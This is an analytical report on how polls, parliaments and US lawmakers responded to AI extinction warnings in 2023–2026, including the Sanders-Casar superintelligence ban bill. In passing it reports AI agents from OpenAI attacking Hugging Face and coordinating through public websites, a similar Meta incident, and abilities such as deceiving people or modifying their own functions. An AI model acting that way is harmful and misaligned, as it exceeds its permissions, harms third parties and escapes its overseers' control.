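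Real incidents also happened in the same months as the warnings. Between Quinnipiac's polls of March and September, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Coxon resigned, several chief executives called for a slower pace and Trump dismissed the danger. Even if concern had jumped between the polls, nobody could have said which of these events caused it. In the September poll, more people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), which suggests that they were not thinking only about extinction warnings.

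More concern also doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI fell from 47% in April 2025 to 45% in March 2026, while the share who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points. The knowledge figures are self-ratings, not test scores, but they don't suggest that people felt better informed after a year of intense coverage.

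### Beliefs that carry little weight

Many people who say AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat it as a priority. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Extinction seemed likely to 27% of voters, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI. One might expect people who truly believed AI would kill everyone to rank it above food prices.

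Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. A limit of two issues leaves out many things people care about, and someone who expects extinction in a century may reasonably put this year's rent first. SmarterArticles makes a similar leap when it points out that AI was missing from a Gallup survey of national worries in March 2026. Gallup asked about a fixed set of 16 categories, and AI wasn't one of them.

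People can use AI and still sincerely believe it is dangerous. In YouGov's October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, which SmarterArticles treats as a puzzle because many also expected disaster. But a person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and does almost nothing to reduce the risk, much as the barber in Kahan's example could do nothing about the climate. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," said Theusch. Some people who call extinction likely may feel equally powerless, while others may never have thought about it until a pollster asked.

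## Evidence on the attention of lawmakers

Lawmakers can do more about AI than most poll respondents, but they spend very little of their debating time on it. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, covering January 2023 to April 2026. A search for words about AI, automation and algorithms found 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's Gemini to pick out the speeches that connected AI with work, including jobs, wages, skills and employee monitoring.

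| | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeches, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Share of AI speeches tied to work | 18.0% | 33.8% |
| Speeches on AI and work, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Other AI speeches, as a share of all speeches | 0.87% | 1.13% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Speeches about AI and work tripled as a share of debate and accounted for about 60% of the growth in AI speeches. Speeches about other AI topics, from deepfakes to extinction, grew by less than a third.

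The work label is fairly reliable. Gemini agreed with a human coder on 97.8% of 538 speeches, or 0.95 after correcting for chance, though agreement with a second coder fell to 0.68 on a set of deliberately difficult speeches. The count of AI speeches is less precise because it includes every speech that matched Chueri and Törnberg's search, which they kept broad to avoid missing any. They also left out committee hearings, where lawmakers question witnesses. Their data end before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

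Most of the speeches about work did not express alarm. Of the policies speakers proposed, 55.2% would encourage adoption and investment, 21.8% would regulate or restrict AI, 20.6% would provide training and 2.3% would compensate people who lose out. Among speeches that took a clear view, more than 80% of those from parties of the right described AI as an opportunity, while about nine in ten from the radical left described it as a threat. Nobody checked whether the speeches were accurate, so exaggeration could be common in either direction.

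Politicians wrote only a minority of the opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of those newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, which found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in industry 15 and politicians 14. Eleven pieces argued about hypothetical or existential risks. Politicians wrote none of those eleven, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. In a small country, a few people can therefore account for much of the published concern about such risks.

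Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, had co-written two of the opinion pieces, including one titled "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems" (in translation). She disclosed this, and a colleague coded both pieces. A larger limitation is that opinion pieces show what politicians wanted to publish and editors accepted, not what politicians did in office. In addition, the main AI law affecting Sweden was being written in Brussels at the time.

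### What witnesses told the US Senate

Lawmakers learn about AI partly from the people they invite to testify. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, as well as professors, media executives and a state election official.

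Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the numbers are unclear. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but 21 people testified, and ten of 21 is just under half. Leach's list also puts two professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, under both academia and industry. Companies were well represented, but so were people who had publicly criticised them.

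Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. None of these is a warning of extinction. The clearest example of exaggeration concerns cancer. Altman told senators that AI might one day help to cure it, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", presenting a possible future use as a current one. He may not have been thinking of Altman's testimony.

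The evidence that senators took their belief in inevitability from industry is weaker. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive, William Dally, saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken the metaphor from Dally's testimony.

Calling all three beliefs misunderstandings also goes too far. People dispute whether governments could stop AI development and whether American leadership would make AI safer. Leach looked for ideas about technological progress and the public interest that favoured the industry, and doesn't report how often each came up, so the absence of extinction from the three themes doesn't show that senators ignored it. Blumenthal, for example, thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". The hearings do show that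 lawmakers can accept exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated warnings.

### Does extinction distract governments?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines distract individual readers, but many critics are more worried about governments. Their argument has four steps:

1. Lawmakers and officials have limited time, staff and political capital.
2. Talk of extinction leads them to spend more of these on hypothetical future systems.
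3. They take at least some of what they spend from work on present harms, rather than from subjects unrelated to AI.
4. Present harms therefore receive less attention than they would have received otherwise.

Lawmakers have limited time, and some officials have clearly spent part of it on the risk of human extinction from AI. Whether this distracts them from AI's present harms depends mostly on what they would otherwise have worked on. If a committee cancels a hearing on biased hiring software to discuss superintelligence, it has been distracted from a present harm, but not if the cancelled hearing was about college sports.

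*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) gives the best examples of how the distraction might happen. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with leading AI companies, but these covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they didn't apply to products already on sale. Before Congress, Altman proposed licences for future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also argues that treating AI as a security threat moves decisions to bodies such as the G7, where civil rights groups have little access.

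These examples show that talk about future systems can be convenient for a company. But the White House might not have obtained stricter promises about existing products even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, because companies had their own reasons to resist such promises. O'Shaughnessy accepts that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but thinks limited resources often force them to choose.

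Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument differently in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future systems. Their second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

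They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Technology executives had power before the warnings. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the first open letter of 2023, so at least one of the researchers has a stake in the answer, but readers can check these facts.

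Other evidence from 2023 supports the same conclusion. Between June and November, after the two open letters, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. In August the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. This was larger than any grant it had made to the group in the previous four years. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November concerned subjects related to extinction. The organisers said they had chosen dangers that need international action and would leave others to existing processes.

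None of this rules out distraction, because work on present harms can grow and still be smaller than it would have been. Suppose a committee held four hearings on present harms last year and would have held seven this year without any extinction warnings. If it instead holds five, plus two on extinction, present harms get one more hearing than last year but two fewer than they would have had without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues themselves allow for some distraction. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction, so people who disagree about the risks will disagree about how much effort it deserves.

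The parliamentary speeches make it less likely that talk of extinction has drawn much attention away from other harms. Chueri and Törnberg measured debate about AI and work, which tripled in the three years after the open letters. But critics are also concerned about harms other than job losses, such as discrimination. The study grouped speeches about discrimination with other AI speeches, so a fall in their number could have gone unnoticed. A better test would count them separately and compare parliaments that often debated extinction with those that rarely did.

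### Before Coxon's post

Lawmakers had already started much of the work on AI that a viral warning seemed to prompt in September 2026. In March Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to block new data centres until Congress regulated AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). In late July the Senate majority leader, John Thune, told Reuters that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while".

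The summer's break-ins then gave lawmakers specific incidents to respond to. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* describes an August letter in which Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face and a similar incident involving a Meta model.

On 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, calls the bill "forthcoming" but lists its main parts: a permanent ban, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban.

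Several outlets, including the Washington Examiner in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Common Dreams, wrongly reported that Sanders and Casar had already introduced the bill. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), made the same mistake and logged the proposal under incidents and hazards. Sanders and Casar did not release the text until 23 September. Anyone who dates the bill from that release could make the more serious mistake of concluding that Coxon prompted it.

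### From 8 to 23 September

Coxon posted his warning on X on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036, a longer period than the roughly four years in Coxon's warning. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that it could happen "in the next few years".

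Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after "just four months". TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) mentions three years of research, but that figure covers OpenAI and Anthropic together. The two accounts are consistent if he spent most of that time at OpenAI. The length of his time at Anthropic matters because four months gives an employee little chance to see how a company's leaders make decisions.

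The post had 104 million views by Wednesday, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), and passed 150 million on Thursday, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini criticised Coxon for offering no documents, examples or proposed laws. That is a fair objection to the charge that the companies were behaving irresponsibly, because evidence from inside them could have supported it.

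Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe could be partly checked, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed that some developers do hold that belief. "The people building AI" is too broad if it means most of them, given the findings of University College London's survey. Whether AI could kill everyone by 2030 is a disputed judgement. The post was therefore a viral warning containing an exaggerated generalisation, rather than a false report of an event.

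Lawmakers responded quickly. On 10 September, Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company employees, and that it included statements from members who seldom speak forcefully about AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. By 11 September, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender.

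Others besides Coxon sought lawmakers' attention that week. On 9 September OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety rules and emailed congressional offices to ask for legislation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The same day, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face. Blumenthal also wrote to the company, asking about reports that its agents had used public websites to coordinate. Both senators were asking about things that had already happened, although Coxon may have influenced the timing of their letters.

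The warning also put some people off. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This is rare direct evidence of a lawmaker discounting extinction warnings, though it comes from one person. The same lawmaker still supported a special House committee on AI, partly because it would save other members' staff from learning about the subject.

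President Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September and told the United Nations on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders and Casar released their bill the next day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions. The ban, the pause, the agency and the maximum prison sentence were already in the 3 September announcement, so Coxon's post had little visible effect on the bill's main terms.

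The post may have helped the bill win support. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that current AI company employees endorsed it, including an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. But Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised its sponsors for taking the danger seriously, wanted a more measured approach.

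News reports made the proposed ban sound narrower than it was. Roll Call and Cappelletti describe superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition. The definition in the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system could meet that definition without being more intelligent than people. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) attacked the bill for its breadth.

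### Statements, hearings and laws

The bill had not become law by early December. By then, according to Reason, Casar had made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) describes Sanders still urging a pause and a ban in a Senate speech that month.

In September, a count of lawmakers' statements about AI would have shown a surge in attention, but a count of scheduled hearings might have shown none. On 9 September, Common Dreams quoted a complaint that the Senate committee responsible for technology policy had planned no hearings on AI for the next four months. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and Solender saw no sign that its leaders considered the matter urgent. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

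The strongest evidence of a direct effect is a bill that Thune was negotiating with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse cites a Semafor report in which people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. The resignation can't have been the only motive, because Thune had been working on legislation since July or earlier. Coxon may have persuaded the senators to hurry or to agree to terms they had been resisting. The people who spoke to Semafor also called the bill the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the elections, so they may have wanted to link the bill to the biggest story of the week.

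California's legislature had almost certainly drafted and debated two AI laws before Coxon's post. LaCasse, writing in the week of the post, reports that Newsom had recently signed them. One provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

Most of what happened in September would not show up in a count of laws, though counting only statements would exaggerate it. Coxon's post reached lawmakers who had paid little attention to AI, and it may have sped up existing work, but there is no good evidence that it started any of the main bills.

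### Has misinformation produced a law?

Tracing a law to misinformation requires showing that lawmakers heard a claim that was false or misleading at the time, relied on it, and would have acted differently without it. The evidence does not show all three for any law or recorded vote discussed here.

Sanders and Casar's announcement comes closest to meeting the first part, because it overstates a real finding. They wrote that people had recently made new viruses with AI, and took this as proof that AI could help to develop weapons capable of killing tens of millions. Sanders had cited Stanford research on such viruses in August, but the announcement doesn't mention that those viruses infected bacteria. The research may still be relevant to weapons, because the methods could improve, but it did not demonstrate a virus that could harm people.

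The sentence about viruses in the announcement probably made little difference to the bill. The announcement relies mainly on break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged, and on the companies' own promises to stop if their systems became unsafe, so the sponsors would have had almost the same case without that sentence. The same goes for the July bill that cited the attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors had only the early, mistaken account of the agents' motive.

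Misleading claims could also prevent laws. Trump had alleged a conspiracy without evidence, and he opposed the kind of regulation that AI executives were requesting. But he also argued that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins", and this disputed judgement could have led him to the same position. The exaggerated benefits that Leach found in the Senate hearings might have made senators more reluctant to regulate, but so might other factors, such as lobbying or disagreement between the parties.

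The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that misinformation has had no influence. Congress had passed few AI laws whose origins researchers could trace, and a bill that a lawmaker decides not to write leaves no record. Researchers could interview congressional staff about the stories that shaped their drafts. It would be easier to start by searching hearing transcripts for stories already known to be false, such as the one about a drone killing its operator, and checking whether anyone corrected them before the committee acted.
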